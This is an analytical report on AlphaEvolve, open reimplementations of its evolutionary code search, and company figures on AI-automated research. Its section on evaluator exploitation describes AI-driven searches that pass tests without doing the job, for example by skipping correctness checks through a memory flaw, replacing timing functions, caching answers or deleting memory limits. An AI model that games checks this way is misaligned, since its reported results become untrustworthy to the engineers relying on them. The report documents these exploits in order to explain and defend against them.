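A search can also overfit its test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on private tests that the searches had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite gaining on the public tests. Google's tests of the scheduling and tiling rules on unseen inputs guard against overfitting, but its test of the new cache rule does not.

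Noisy tests cause a similar problem, because the highest score among many candidates is often partly luck. Gideoni and colleagues suggest retesting only the best 20% of candidates more thoroughly, which they estimate takes half the resources of testing every candidate that thoroughly. Kernel timings on real chips are also somewhat noisy, so the same precaution makes sense there.

### How a search exploits its evaluator

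Some programs get a high score without doing the job. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Sakana claimed kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. But its paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, and the median kernel among these was only 1.52 times as fast as the original.

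A Twitter user soon found that some of the kernels avoided the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other loopholes in the tasks. It apologized, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper.

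*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw that allowed a memory exploit in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. The evaluator first ran a trusted program to get the right answer, say the numbers 3 and 7. It then ran the new kernel, which could receive the same memory for its output. If the kernel wrote nothing, the 3 and the 7 were still there, so the evaluator marked the kernel correct and recorded an extremely short running time. The fix was to run the new kernel first, before the right answer was in memory.

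An evolutionary search makes such a flaw worse. A kernel that skips half its work runs faster, so the search saves it and shows it to the model as a good example. A single shortcut, even an accidental one, can then spread through the whole population. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues found on the transaction task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

That exploit produced the apparent fivefold lead over repeated sampling. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that every transaction appeared. The winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found this exploit. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it, and ten runs have a 40% chance of finding it at least once. A team that runs more searches and keeps the highest-scoring program is therefore more likely to end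 up with one that exploits the evaluator.

Fixing the memory flaw did not remove every loophole. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), Sakana researchers later built a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench and reported finding fake speedups of 50 to 120 times on KernelBench. Some kernels contained ready-made answers for the test inputs, and others relied on special properties of the test weights. The researchers excluded the tasks that allowed this.

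Later benchmarks check for cheating during the test. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, uses automatic checks while each kernel runs and a language model that reviews its code. Together these rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The table lists the four most common exploits.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
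| Replacing the timing functions so that they report shorter times | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer does not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving answers during the correctness test and reusing them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

A kernel can also get a fast time by calling an existing library instead of doing the computation itself. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among common tricks, along with writing a CUDA kernel and then never calling it. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can confirm that the output is correct and trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

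Engineers can also compare a claimed time with the minimum the hardware allows. The 8,192 × 8,192 multiplication in the tiling example takes a TPU v6e at least 1.2 milliseconds, so a kernel timed at 0.1 milliseconds has skipped work, reduced the precision or caused a timing error. This check catches only times below the minimum, so a false gain of 20% would pass unless the code was already close to that limit.

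AlphaEvolve's tiling and scheduling rules were safer to optimize because neither could make a program's answer wrong. The scheduling rule could still have exploited an unrealistic simulator, as an early cache rule did with ChampSim. Google's measurements after the rollout are the best protection against this, because a gain that existed only in the simulator would not have appeared in the real fleet.

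### The work of setting goals

People have to find these flaws and decide what a good result is. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used AlphaEvolve for three months. They started more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each. They typically ran short experiments, looked at the results, changed the goal or the evaluator, and let a search run for days only once the setup seemed right.

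One participant wanted to cut every edge of a geometric object with as few flat cuts as possible. As with the touching cylinders, simply counting gave no credit for near misses. After talking with Google's team, the participant considered giving partial credit for the edges that were cut and a large penalty for any that remained. Choosing a score like this required knowing both the mathematics and how AlphaEvolve tends to respond to a score.

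Programs often cheated. One created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant, which fooled the evaluator. Another participant recalled that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Google had added an assistant that looked for known loopholes before a search began, and a quick trial stage that let users inspect the first results. Both helped, but new exploits still appeared during the searches.

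Another assistant turns a plain description into a first program and an evaluator. It uses what Google's experts learned over months of refining goals. This let participants who rarely wrote code start experiments easily. Automation can therefore do much of the work of writing an evaluator, but people still have to notice when the evaluator rewards the wrong thing.

AlphaEvolve works largely on its own within a run, where it can write and test tens of thousands of programs over several days, but people use the results of one run to decide what the next should look for. The study probably understates how much help a newcomer needs, since the participants could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for advice throughout. It also didn't measure the participants' working hours or compare the participants with mathematicians who used other tools.

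Infrastructure work may need less human effort per search than mathematics, because Google can use the same timing tests for many kernels and the same data-center simulator for many scheduling rules, whereas a mathematician usually needs a new evaluator for each new problem. Engineers also tend to start with a clearer goal, such as a shorter running time. A good evaluator may take months to build, but it can then be used for many searches, as long as someone keeps checking that it still matches the real system.

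## Independent reimplementations and their results

Google has published AlphaEvolve's design, many of the mathematical constructions it found, and one piece of production code, Borg's scheduling rule. It has not released AlphaEvolve's code, the tiling rule, Gemini's kernels, or the data-center simulator and workload records used in the scheduling search. Google has also not said how many attempts AlphaEvolve needed for its mathematical results, so costs cannot be compared directly, as Liu, Agarwal and colleagues note in *EvoX* (2026).

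Google Cloud customers can run AlphaEvolve on their own problems, but they cannot repeat Google's searches. Other researchers have therefore rebuilt AlphaEvolve's loop and tested it on problems with public evaluators. Most of these problems are mathematical, but a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has also tested it on computer-systems problems that resemble Google's.

### The open systems

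OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025, is the closest copy. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Barbarians at the Gate* as an implementation of AlphaEvolve's main ideas. It has a mix of language models, a pool of parallel evaluators, and a database with islands and a MAP-Elites grid. It leaves out some features, including the prompts that evolve alongside the programs.

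Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve chooses parents differently. *Let the Barbarians In*, a December 2025 sequel by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, reports that the system favors programs that are unusual or have produced few children, and never builds on a program that failed the correctness test. Every ten iterations, it makes 12 extra model calls to summarize what has worked and recommend what to try next. On a data-transfer task, one recommendation was to reuse network links to save money, which caused congestion and lowered the scores.

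CodeEvolve comes from the Brazilian company Inter&Co and two universities. The system alternates between refinement and exploration (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *CODEEVOLVE*). In a refinement step, the model improves a strong program, given the program's last few ancestors. In an exploratory step, a model rewrites the prompt, then uses the new prompt to change a randomly chosen program. Exploratory steps start at 20% of the total and can rise to 50% when progress stalls.

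Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 and with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B. On nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, the best Gemini runs cost $17 to $77 and took 6 to 19 hours, while the best Qwen runs cost $2 to $27 and took 2 to 54 hours. Beating AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles took about 900 calls and $6 with Qwen, and about 400 calls and $35 with Gemini. Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern inside AlphaEvolve.

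CodeEvolve also provides outside evidence on the design of AlphaEvolve's database. On a packing of 32 circles, it beat AlphaEvolve's score only with a MAP-Elites grid and islands that exchanged programs with their two neighbors. It fell short when the islands exchanged no programs or when every island exchanged programs with every other. But Liu and colleagues found that MAP-Elites lagged behind simpler strategies on the Heilbronn problem, in which points must be placed so that they form no small triangles. Keeping a wide variety of programs apparently helps on some problems and slows the search on others.

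*ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that, unlike AlphaEvolve, trains its language model by reinforcement learning during the search. Using an open model with only 8 billion parameters, it set records on two of AlphaEvolve's problems. In tests with two models and four tasks, search with training consistently beat search without it. The trained models also made faster progress on tasks they had not been trained on. Novikov and colleagues had suggested something similar for Gemini, so ThetaEvolve is early evidence that such training can work. It needs more equipment than the other systems, and Assumpção and colleagues lacked the resources to rerun it.

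EvoX, from the Berkeley group, rewrites its own search strategy, meaning the rule that decides which programs the model sees and what kind of change to request. It begins by choosing programs at random. After every window of $W$ attempts (10 in a run of 100), it checks how far the best score has risen, from $s_{\text{start}}$ to $s_{\text{end}}$, and rates the strategy by

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

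The logarithm gives more credit for improving an already high score, since such gains are usually harder. If the score has hardly moved, GPT-5 writes a new strategy based on the ratings of earlier strategies and a summary of the current programs.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a program that filters a noisy signal. Refining only the best program did not improve the score. EvoX then switched to pairing programs with different strengths, such as one that smoothed well but reacted slowly and one that reacted fast, and the score rose by 0.119. Bolder rewrites added 0.056, and small adjustments at the end added 0.022. The final score was 34% higher than a search that kept choosing at random achieved.

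A sixth system, DeepEvolve, searches the web for relevant papers and writes a proposal before it changes any code. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*. It can edit several files at once and tries to repair programs that crash. On predicting the properties of molecules, it raised the score from 0.791 to 0.815, while 100 iterations without web research reached only 0.797. The paper calls the system without web research AlphaEvolve, but it is OpenEvolve. DeepEvolve's 666% improvement at packing circles is due in large part to a starting program that often produced invalid packings. None of its nine tasks concerned infrastructure.

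### Comparisons with AlphaEvolve's published scores

Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of the nine problems. The table uses CodeEvolve's best result with either model.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve | CodeEvolve's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 0.005% better |
| 32 circles in a square | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 0.06% better |
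| 21 circles in a rectangle | higher | 2.36583 | 2.36583 | equal |
| Spreading out 16 points in a plane | lower | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 0.0003% better |
| Spreading out 14 points in space | lower | 4.16585 | 4.16579 | 0.001% better |
| Packing 11 hexagons | lower | 3.93009 | 3.93794 | 0.2% worse |
| Packing 12 hexagons | lower | 3.94191 | 4.00001 | 1.5% worse |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | 0.7% worse |
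| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.96102 | 0.88110 | 8.3% worse |

CodeEvolve's wins over AlphaEvolve are tiny, and most of its losses are much larger. Tiny wins are normal where the record may already be close to the best possible answer, but they are weak evidence of which system searches better. One win may be a tie, because Liu and colleagues report AlphaEvolve's score on the 14-point problem as 4.16579, the same as CodeEvolve's.

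ThetaEvolve did better on the inequalities. Its bound of 1.50313 on the first inequality was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's, but its bound of 0.947 on the second was 1.5% worse. It also matched CodeEvolve's result of 2.63598 on the 26-circle packing problem.

With Gemini 3 Pro and only 100 attempts per run, EvoX equaled or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven problems. With GPT-5, it did so on two, judging by the rounded scores, so the choice of model explains part of EvoX's success. Gemini 3 Pro is much newer than the two Gemini 2.0 models in the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, and a newer model's training data may also include AlphaEvolve's solutions. The abstract of *EvoX* lists AlphaEvolve among the systems that EvoX beat on most of "nearly 200" tasks, but only the seven problems above had an AlphaEvolve score to compare with.

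These comparisons show that developers can now match AlphaEvolve on many of its public problems without Google's software or a large budget, but they can't show which system is more efficient. Later developers also knew which scores were achievable, an advantage AlphaEvolve lacked.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

A comparison is fairer when every system has the same model and budget. Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve three times each on the nine problems, all with Qwen3-Coder-30B. CodeEvolve had the best result on six problems, OpenEvolve on two and ShinkaEvolve on one. Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, originally a tool for improving prompts. On eight mathematical problems, EvoX was best or tied for best on seven with GPT-5 and on all eight with Gemini 3 Pro.

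In both studies, the researchers' own system performed best. They know best how to set it up, and independent tests can give different results. Liu and colleagues report that EvoX had the best average on a data-transfer task, while Oved and colleagues at IBM ranked it last on a similar task, judging by a typical run.

The number of attempts also affects the ranking, because a system that improves slowly but steadily looks worse in a short test. With GPT-5 and 100 attempts, OpenEvolve's best packing of 26 circles scored 2.541. In Assumpção and colleagues' comparison, OpenEvolve reached 2.625 with the cheaper Qwen model, and similar runs of CodeEvolve tested hundreds or thousands of programs.

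The cheapest system depends on the score required. To score above 0.031 on the Heilbronn problem with GPT-5, EvoX and GEPA each needed less than $1 in model calls, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. GEPA then stopped improving at 0.0323, but EvoX reached 0.0339.

For infrastructure, the most useful equal-budget comparison is by Cheng and colleagues, who ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten systems tasks. Each framework got three runs of 100 attempts per task with each of two models, which makes 20 comparisons. By the averages in their table, OpenEvolve led in ten, GEPA in seven and ShinkaEvolve in four, with one tie counted twice. Their text gives nine, six and eight, but those add up to 23 wins, more than the 21 possible with one tie. No framework led in every comparison, so an engineer with a new problem would do well to try more than one.

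### Load balancing, cloud scheduling and other systems tasks

The Berkeley group's October 2025 study covered 11 tasks, mostly with OpenEvolve. Different students worked on the tasks over one summer and used different settings. The December study repeated most of the tasks, and the table gives its main results.

| Task | Compared with | Best reported gain | Search time | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
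| Balancing load across a model's experts | an AI lab's private program | same balance, computed 13 times as fast | 5 hours | up to $15 |
| Placing models on GPUs | published method | 20.9% cheaper | 1 hour | up to $15 |
| Running jobs on cheap cloud machines, one region | published rule | savings 7% higher on average | 5 hours | up to $30 |
| The same in several regions | the researchers' own rule | 26% cheaper | 3 hours | up to $25 |
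| Reordering tables for a language model | published method | similar cache use, 3.9 times as fast | 1 hour | up to $20 |
| Ordering database transactions in advance | published rule | "60% better" | under 2 hours | up to $20 |
| Controlling network congestion | published method | queues 49% shorter, similar throughput | 1 hour | up to $15 |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | published method | none | 1 hour | up to $15 |

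The costs exclude the researchers' work on prompts, evaluators and test set-ups, which typically took a few hours to a few days. For several tasks, they could reuse a simulator from an earlier paper. A company that had to build its own simulator would spend far more on it than on model calls.

The load-balancing task concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts but use only a few for each token. Popular experts can overload the GPUs that hold them, so the software has to copy and rearrange experts as demand changes. In the October study, a public program from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which puts each expert on the least-loaded GPU that has space, took 540 milliseconds. A private program from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve found a program that took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The search used two small Gemini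 models, took five hours and cost less than $10.

OpenEvolve's program assigns experts to GPUs in order of load, starting with the busiest and reversing direction after each round. Suppose eight experts have loads from 8 down to 1, and each of four GPUs takes two. The GPUs receive 8, 7, 6 and 5 in one direction, then 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the other, so each has a total load of 9. The program can calculate all these positions at once instead of checking every GPU in a loop. The lab's private program used the same pattern. Since that program was never public, Cheng and colleagues think it very unlikely that it was in Gemini's training data.

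In December, a good ShinkaEvolve run produced a program that took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the private program. On the combined score for balance and speed, however, ShinkaEvolve's runs averaged 0.118 with GPT-5 and 0.120 with Gemini 3 Pro, below the expert solution's 0.127. The speedup also applies only to calculating the new arrangement. If a system did this once a minute and had to wait for the result, the faster program would save about 0.03% of its time.

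The cloud-machine task is closer to Borg's work, since it also requires making decisions without knowing the future. Cloud companies sell spare capacity, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but they can take it back at any time. For a job with a deadline, the task is to decide when to use a spot instance, when to pay full price and when to wait. The best published rule requires steady progress, so a six-hour job due in ten hours should have three hours of work done after five. A job that has fallen behind must use any available machine, even one that may be taken back before the job has restarted.

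OpenEvolve's rule from October tracks how long spot instances have lasted recently and passes up short-lived ones while there is still time to wait. The rule raised the average saving by 7%, but the search found it only on attempt 389 of 400. In December, when the limit was 100 attempts, OpenEvolve's rules cost on average 6% more than the published rule when the search used Gemini 3 Pro and 11% more when it used GPT-5. Only GEPA beat the published rule within that limit, by 6% with Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% with GPT-5. A search of this kind can therefore look like a failure if it stops early.

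No published rule covered multiple regions at once, so the researchers extended the single-region rule themselves and used that as the baseline. The gain over this baseline is 26% in their tables but 17% in the December text, and the three-run averages in the December study imply 12% to 14%. The gain looks real, but the baseline was easier to beat than a rule that experts had refined for years.

The gain on database transactions comes from an easier version of the problem. The published rule has to choose the order quickly, with only partial knowledge of what each transaction will read and write. Under the same limits, OpenEvolve only reproduced the published rule, probably because it was in its models' training data. It did better only when it could examine all the transactions in advance and take longer to compute the order. Borg has no such advance information, so this gain is weak evidence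 about scheduling in a live data center.

The reported size of the gain also varies. Cheng and colleagues reported 34% less running time in October, while the December study reported a 60% gain. Each published score matches one million divided by a whole number, presumably the length of the schedule. By that formula, the expert rule takes 367 time units and OpenEvolve's best program takes 234. That is 36% less time, or 57% more work per unit of time, so the two reported figures may describe nearly the same improvement.

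EvoX, published in February 2026, improved on several of these results. On placing models on GPUs, it scored 30.5, compared with 21.9 for the experts and about 26.3 for each of the other systems. The averages show that only one of EvoX's six runs scored that high. On planning data transfers, where the December study had found no improvement, EvoX's best plan cost $623.69, 0.4% less than the experts' $626.24.

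### What people still decided

The Berkeley experiments also measured how much the researchers' choices affected the outcome. On the cloud-machine task, a search given only the average cost reduced it by 7.7%. Adding the five worst cases increased the reduction to 13.0%, but a breakdown of every case gave only 10.2%, apparently because the programs overfitted. The load-balancing search stalled after 12 attempts. Its score rose by 28% after the researchers suggested allocating copies in proportion to demand.

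The starting program also affected the results on the cloud-machine task, where the search found better rules when it started from a simple rule than from the best published one, which it changed only slightly. AlphaEvolve might likewise have found a different and possibly better scheduling formula if it had started from a weaker rule than Borg's production one, but Google has not reported trying this.

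Cheng and colleagues found that programs cheated more often when the model could rewrite a whole file. In the GPU task, one program deleted the memory limit and ignored the resulting error. In the data-transfer task, another cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. AlphaEvolve's markers, which show which code can evolve, can prevent this kind of cheating if the user keeps such limits outside that code.

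### From a simulator to a production fleet

The Berkeley studies make Google's account more plausible by showing that outsiders can use the published method, with models anyone can pay for, to improve expert-written code for load balancing and scheduling. But most of their gains were measured in simulators, some of them very simple. The load-balancing simulator has 168 lines of code, and the transaction simulator assumes that every operation takes the same time. The case studies do not include a production rollout like the one Google reports for its scheduling rule.

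Some of Google's results are also harder to reproduce than others. Cheng and colleagues expect the method to work best on a small, self-contained piece of code with a cheap and reliable test. They consider it too slow or expensive when each test takes hours of GPU time, as in large-scale training. Google avoided such long tests for Gemini's kernel by timing only the kernel, but outsiders have neither the kernel nor its real input shapes.

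Outsiders could test Google's scheduling rule more directly than its other production results, but the Berkeley studies did not include it. Running the rule on public workload records could show whether it strands less capacity than best fit. That test could not confirm Google's 0.7% figure, which depends on Google's own jobs and machines and on the unpublished rule that the new one replaced.

The result of such a test would also depend heavily on the workload. Assumpção and colleagues used CodeEvolve to write rules for one-dimensional bin packing, the problem on which FunSearch beat the best-fit heuristic, and compared them with rules from an older system called Evolution of Heuristics. With bins of capacity 100, CodeEvolve's best rules used 3.2% to 4.2% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the older system's used 0.6% to 2.2% more. With bins of capacity 500, CodeEvolve's rules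 did better, using at most 0.2% more bins than the minimum, compared with 0.6% to 2.1% more for the older system.

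## What rival developers can match and what they lack

The Berkeley group, IBM and others worked with public evaluators and small budgets. The companies competing with Google to build the best models have, like Google, large computing budgets and engineers who specialize in tuning kernels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each published figures on how much of this work AI now does for them. Most of these figures are test speeds, shares of work or task success rates, so they can't be compared directly with Google's reported savings of 0.7% of its fleet's computing capacity and 1% of a model's training time.

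### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic runs the same code-optimization test on every model it releases, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

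The size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean that Anthropic trains Claude 52 times as fast. If a small program uses only 1% of a chip's peak speed, a 52-fold speedup brings it to 52%. A production run that already uses 40% of the peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast, unless someone also finds a way to do less arithmetic. Favaro and Clark warn in a footnote against reading the result as a real-world training speedup. They consider the comparison between models, and between models and people, more informative than the multiple.

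That comparison is relevant to AlphaEvolve because the task had a fixed goal and an automatic test, as AlphaEvolve requires. In a year, a general-purpose model went from slightly below the human mark to far above it. Favaro and Clark mention no database of programs, islands or other evolutionary machinery, which is consistent with the experiments in which repeated sampling came close to evolutionary search. But Favaro and Clark do not say how long Claude worked, what the computing cost, or how far a person would get in a week, so the test does not show how much cheaper Claude is than an engineer.

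Anthropic also reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Fixing such failures sooner can save a lot of computing, although it doesn't make any kernel faster.

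### Shares of research work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5. The company based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

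The share of work that AI leads can rise even if people do as much work as before. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and AI leads one of them. If AI then leads 34 more that nobody would otherwise have done, it leads 35 of 134, or 26%, while people still do the other 99. This effect may account for part of Anthropic's increase, because the company wrote in June that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may misjudge work done by AI.

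OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent achieves anything. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures.

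By October, the ratio had risen to 5.7, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for work that agents do on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also depended heavily on the kind of work:

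| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The figure for research infrastructure comes from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and covers a broader category than the other figures.

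The lowest rate is for the kind of code closest to AlphaEvolve's work on attention. Yet a 25% success rate can be enough if an automatic test catches the failures. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may repeat the same error every time. But a lab with a reliable automatic test can get far more out of the same model than a lab whose engineers must read every attempt.

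There is little sign that Google's general-purpose agents are far ahead of its rivals'. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the two numbers don't show which company is ahead.

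All of this evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls such releases patchy and voluntary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track a wider set of measures, including how much of their research spending goes to capital rather than labor. A measure of compute saved per unit of model performance would be more useful for a comparison with AlphaEvolve, but OpenAI's September post doesn't include one.

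### Meta's kernels

Meta has published the closest counterpart to Google's kernel work. *KernelEvolve* (2025, revised July 2026) describes a system that writes kernels for the models that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. These models run on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. KernelEvolve mostly writes in Triton, a kernel language that compilers can translate for all three.

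KernelEvolve builds a tree of kernels. At each step it picks a promising kernel, has a language model change it, and tests the result. It can pick the fastest kernel every time, keep a varied population as AlphaEvolve does, or use Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its attempts between strong branches and branches it has hardly tried. A kernel's score is its speedup over PyTorch's compiled code, so a kernel that runs twice as fast scores 2. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero.

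Meta's engineers report that KernelEvolve runs continuously in production and writes kernels for hundreds of models, which together serve billions of people a day. The table gives some of their results.

| Kernel | Purpose | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, backward pass | training on MTIA | 17 |
| Batch Event Truncate | preparing data | 9.8 |
| One-dimensional convolution | convolutional models | 6.5 |
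| Attention | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 |
| Optimized FM | ranking | 4.0 |
| PFFN | ranking | 2.5 |
| Sparse inverted index | retrieval | 1.25 |

These multiples are not directly comparable with Google's much smaller 23%, because Google compared its tiling rule with one that experts had written for the same kernel, while Meta compared its kernels with PyTorch. In the MaxKernel tests, switching to an expert-written baseline reduced the speedup from a factor of 2.69 to 1.11. Meta's engineers describe their kernels as competitive with expert ones, so an expert with enough time could probably have achieved most of these speedups.

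Amdahl's law applies to Meta as well. If a kernel takes up 1% of a model's running time, making the kernel 17 times as fast cuts the model's total running time by 0.94%.

Meta also benefits when KernelEvolve writes a kernel for an operation that had none. Its ad models use more than 200 operations to prepare data before the neural network runs. If even one of them has no kernel for Meta's MTIA chips, Meta may have to run the data preparation on separate servers. For one production model, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds without these extra servers and within 97 milliseconds with them. A company with an unusual chip may therefore care more about having a usable kernel for every operation than about speeding up the kernels it has. Google has used its own chips for much longer than Meta has, so it is presumably missing fewer kernels.

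KernelEvolve can use Anthropic's Claude 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 or Meta's own models, so a developer does not need a leading model of its own if it is willing to send its kernel code to a competitor. The outside models learned little about Meta's MTIA chip in training because Meta keeps the chip's details private. Meta's engineers therefore built a library of documents on the chip's limits and on useful techniques, and the system adds the relevant parts to each prompt.

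Amazon, AMD and researchers at Tsinghua University have also built systems that write Triton kernels. In *KernelEvolve*, Meta's engineers call such systems research prototypes because their developers tested them on standard operations with fixed input sizes instead of live workloads. For large matrix multiplications, developers can also use optimized libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS and DeepSeek's DeepGEMM. These libraries give Nvidia's customers some of the tuning that Google has to do itself for TPUs. This makes it harder for AlphaEvolve to give Google a lead in matrix multiplication, although a library cannot cover every unusual matrix shape in a particular model.

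### AlphaEvolve as a cloud service

In principle, rivals can also rent AlphaEvolve from Google. Google opened it to selected cloud customers in December 2025. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release on 9 July 2026, and *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it is part of the company's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

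The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Software on the customer's side requests new candidate programs from Google's service, runs them through the evaluator and sends back the scores. The evaluator can run anywhere, so a company can keep its workload records and simulators to itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran its tests on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD GPUs, so the service is not limited to TPUs. The laboratory's Oscar Hernandez Mendoza calls the work "an encouraging first step" but does not report a speedup.

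In the most relevant commercial example, the payments company Klarna reports that AlphaEvolve doubled the throughput of one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines and improved the model's quality. The search tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, or about one every five minutes. By Amdahl's law, the code that AlphaEvolve changed must have taken at least half of the original running time.

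Other customers report a wide range of gains:

- FM Logistic, a warehouse operator, improved its routing by 10.4% over what it calls an already highly optimized method.
- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, sped up its software by 15–20%.
- Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, cut running time by more than 90% on benchmark data and improved forecasts too.
- Pebble used AlphaEvolve to replace a fixed correction factor in an Nvidia tool that predicts how fast GPUs will run a model. This cut the tool's errors by 56%.

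Google chose these examples to sell the service. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote 16 organizations and mention no failed searches, and most of the quotes give neither the baseline nor the test procedure. Pebble's 56% figure refers to the accuracy of a prediction, not the speed of a model. The examples show that AlphaEvolve can find improvements on code and machines that its developers do not control, but they are weaker evidence of how large a gain a typical customer should expect.

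Developers of competing models have reason to avoid the service, because the code that AlphaEvolve is allowed to change and the scores of every candidate pass through Google's systems. Together, these could reveal a good deal about how a rival trains its models. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius give no price in the announcement and do not discuss whether AI developers that compete with Google may use the service on their training code, which would depend on the contract. The answer may matter little to a large lab, since it can run one of the open systems with its own model and keep everything in-house.

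### What spreads and what stays inside

Anyone can copy the search method, which is public. Capable models are for sale, and the model calls in the Berkeley searches cost at most $30 per task. That expense would hardly slow a large lab, since the median OpenAI researcher's agents use $2,400 worth of model calls a day at list prices. Published rules are even easier to copy, because a company can test the seven-line scheduling formula without running a search.

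Good evaluators are much harder to copy. Google could test scheduling rules in its own simulator on records of real workloads. A rival would need enough records of its own jobs, since those are the ones it wants to schedule. It would also need a simulator whose results match its real machines. Building one takes engineering time, and the company will discover some of the simulator's errors only after an evolved rule has exploited them.

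Some developers could not use a better placement rule even if they had one. A lab that rents machines from a cloud company can arrange its own jobs on them, but the cloud company decides which physical machine hosts each virtual one. The cloud company also keeps the capacity that better packing recovers, so the lab benefits only if competition forces the company to lower its prices.

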